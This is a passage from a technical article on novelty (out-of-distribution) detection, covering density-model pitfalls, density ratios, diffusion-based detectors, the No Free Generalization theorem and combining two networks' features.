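3. Rotate the inside of the circle by an angle that depends on the distance from its centre. The angle is 180 degrees at the distance of the two points, so they trade places, and falls to zero at the edge of the circle.
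4. Undo the first two steps.

The rotation preserves volume, so uniform data remain uniform and the last step restores the original distribution. In more than two dimensions, the rotation is within a ball, in a plane through the two points. An ordinary photograph and a bizarre one can therefore swap places in the Gaussian, even though the model fits the familiar data perfectly both before and after the swap.

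Training is unlikely to produce this particular map by accident. But the theorem shows that preserving all information and fitting the familiar data exactly do not determine which inputs look novel. That also depends on the architecture and the training procedure, and nobody designed either to rank photographs by how unusual they are to a person.

### Better models and worse detectors

Improving a model's fit to the familiar data can even make detection worse. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values have mean 0, novel values have mean 2, and both are normally distributed with variance 1. A model centred at 0 describes the familiar data perfectly and gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the familiar data terribly, but its density then falls from left to right across the data, and the AUROC rises to 0.921, the best any score can achieve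 here. If the novel values had mean −2 instead, the shifted model would have an AUROC of 0.079.

They found a similar conflict in real features. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, as the Mahalanobis score does, and then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. As they did this, detection steadily improved even though the fit to familiar data got steadily worse. This would not happen in every network, because in Kamoi and Kobayashi's CIFAR-10 network the directions with little variance were the useful ones for detection, and treating all directions alike would have hidden them. For image models trained on celebrity faces, Li and colleagues found no strong relation between how well a model fitted the faces and how well it detected CIFAR-10 images.

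A ratio of two densities avoids the problem with coordinates. If $p$ is the familiar density and $q$ a background density, a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels in $p/q$. In the example with means 0 and 2, the ratio of the two true densities depends only on how far to the right a value lies, so it also reaches 0.921. But the engineer must choose $q$. Le Lan and Dinh list several options, including the familiar density blurred with noise and a broader collection that contains the familiar data. They acknowledge that each is a guess about what novel inputs look like. Density ratios need the same kind of knowledge as outlier exposure, although the assumption is explicit.

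### Detectors based on diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. Researchers have used them in several ways to detect novel images, with mixed results. Li and colleagues scored images by the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, but the scores failed to detect novel images.

Yang, Yu and Desell also scored their diffusion method, which fills in hidden squares of an image, by the pixel error between the result and the original. On held-out facial expressions, cars and dishes, the AUROC was between 0.516 and 0.553, no better overall than with the perceptual measure reported earlier. A likely reason is that a model that has learned to draw faces in general can complete an angry face about as well as a happy one. The perceptual measure also relies on the features of another trained network, so using it brings back a feature map and its invariances.

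Other results are more encouraging. In the skin-lesion tests, the only method that did not do worse on dissimilar colours was one that reconstructs images with a diffusion model. The detector in *DUO* also did fairly well on near-distribution tests, though it uses an image generator's features rather than its density. Diffusion models seem most useful when the novelty disrupts an image's appearance. When a new class is made of familiar parts, they have much the same difficulty as other methods that learn without labels.

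### No Free Generalization

Each repair preserves some information and leaves some out. Federici and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for any representation that compresses its input. In their No Free Generalization theorem, $z$ and $z'$ are two representations of $x$, and $z'$ contains less information about it. Some label $y$ then exists with

$$I(y; z) > I(y; z') = 0$$

so $z$ helps to predict the label and $z'$ does not help at all. If $z$ is the input itself and $x$ is discrete, it follows that every representation that discards information is completely blind to some label that the input does reveal.

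The proof constructs a label $y$ that is independent of $z'$ but that, together with $z'$, determines $x$ completely. It then shows that $x$ carries at least $H(x) - I(x; z')$ bits about $y$, which is the amount of information about $x$ that $z'$ discarded.

The theorem's label may have to be partly random. Suppose $x$ is equally likely to be A, B or C, and the representation records only whether it is A. The label could be 1 for B, 0 for C and the result of a coin toss for A. Knowing whether $x$ is A reveals nothing about this label, while knowing $x$ reveals two thirds of a bit. Without a coin toss, no label is independent of the representation unless it is the same for A, B and C. The representation may therefore still carry some information about ordinary labels. In either case, it cannot distinguish B from C, so if B is familiar and C is novel, a detector that uses only the representation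 cannot flag C without also flagging B.

The lost information may also be useless, such as random noise from the camera's sensor. The theorem does not establish whether that information includes the signs of a new disease. Yang, Yu and Desell note that the theorem alone does not guarantee that detection will fail, and they developed the label blindness theorem to identify conditions under which detection must fail. They conclude from both results that no single method that learns without labels can work for every possible set of classes.

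### What a second model adds

Two networks with features $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ together form one larger representation, $(f(x), g(x))$. It contains at least as much information as either network's features alone, and two inputs share the same combined representation only if they have the same features in both networks. Adding a second model can therefore distinguish inputs that the first cannot. However many models are added, the theorem still applies unless the combined representation preserves all information about the input.

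The second model helps less the more its blind spots overlap with those of the first. If each model misses 10% of dangerous inputs, both miss only 1% when the misses are independent, but 10% when they miss the same inputs. Shared training data, augmentations and starting weights make overlap more likely. The blind spots of CLIP and DINOv2 overlap only partly, since DINOv2 separated the CLIP-blind pairs.

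How an engineer combines the models also matters. Federici and colleagues use a case in which a label records whether two independent random bits differ, so each bit alone reveals nothing about the label but the two together determine it. Suppose familiar inputs always have equal bits and novel ones always have different bits, with 0 and 1 equally common in both groups. If one network records the first bit and the other records the second, each network's feature has the same distribution on novel inputs as on familiar ones. A system that raises an alarm when either network does will therefore perform at chance, while a density fitted to both features at once separates the two groups perfectly. The domain filter also gives separate verdicts, so it could miss an input that combines a familiar part with a familiar setting where it does not belong.

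Fitting one density to both sets of features would address this, but it adds many irrelevant directions that can hide a small difference. However the engineer combines the models, the second one's value as a check depends on the share of the first one's misses that it catches, and its overall detection rate is a poor guide to that share. The engineer can measure the share only for kinds of novelty that somebody has thought to collect.
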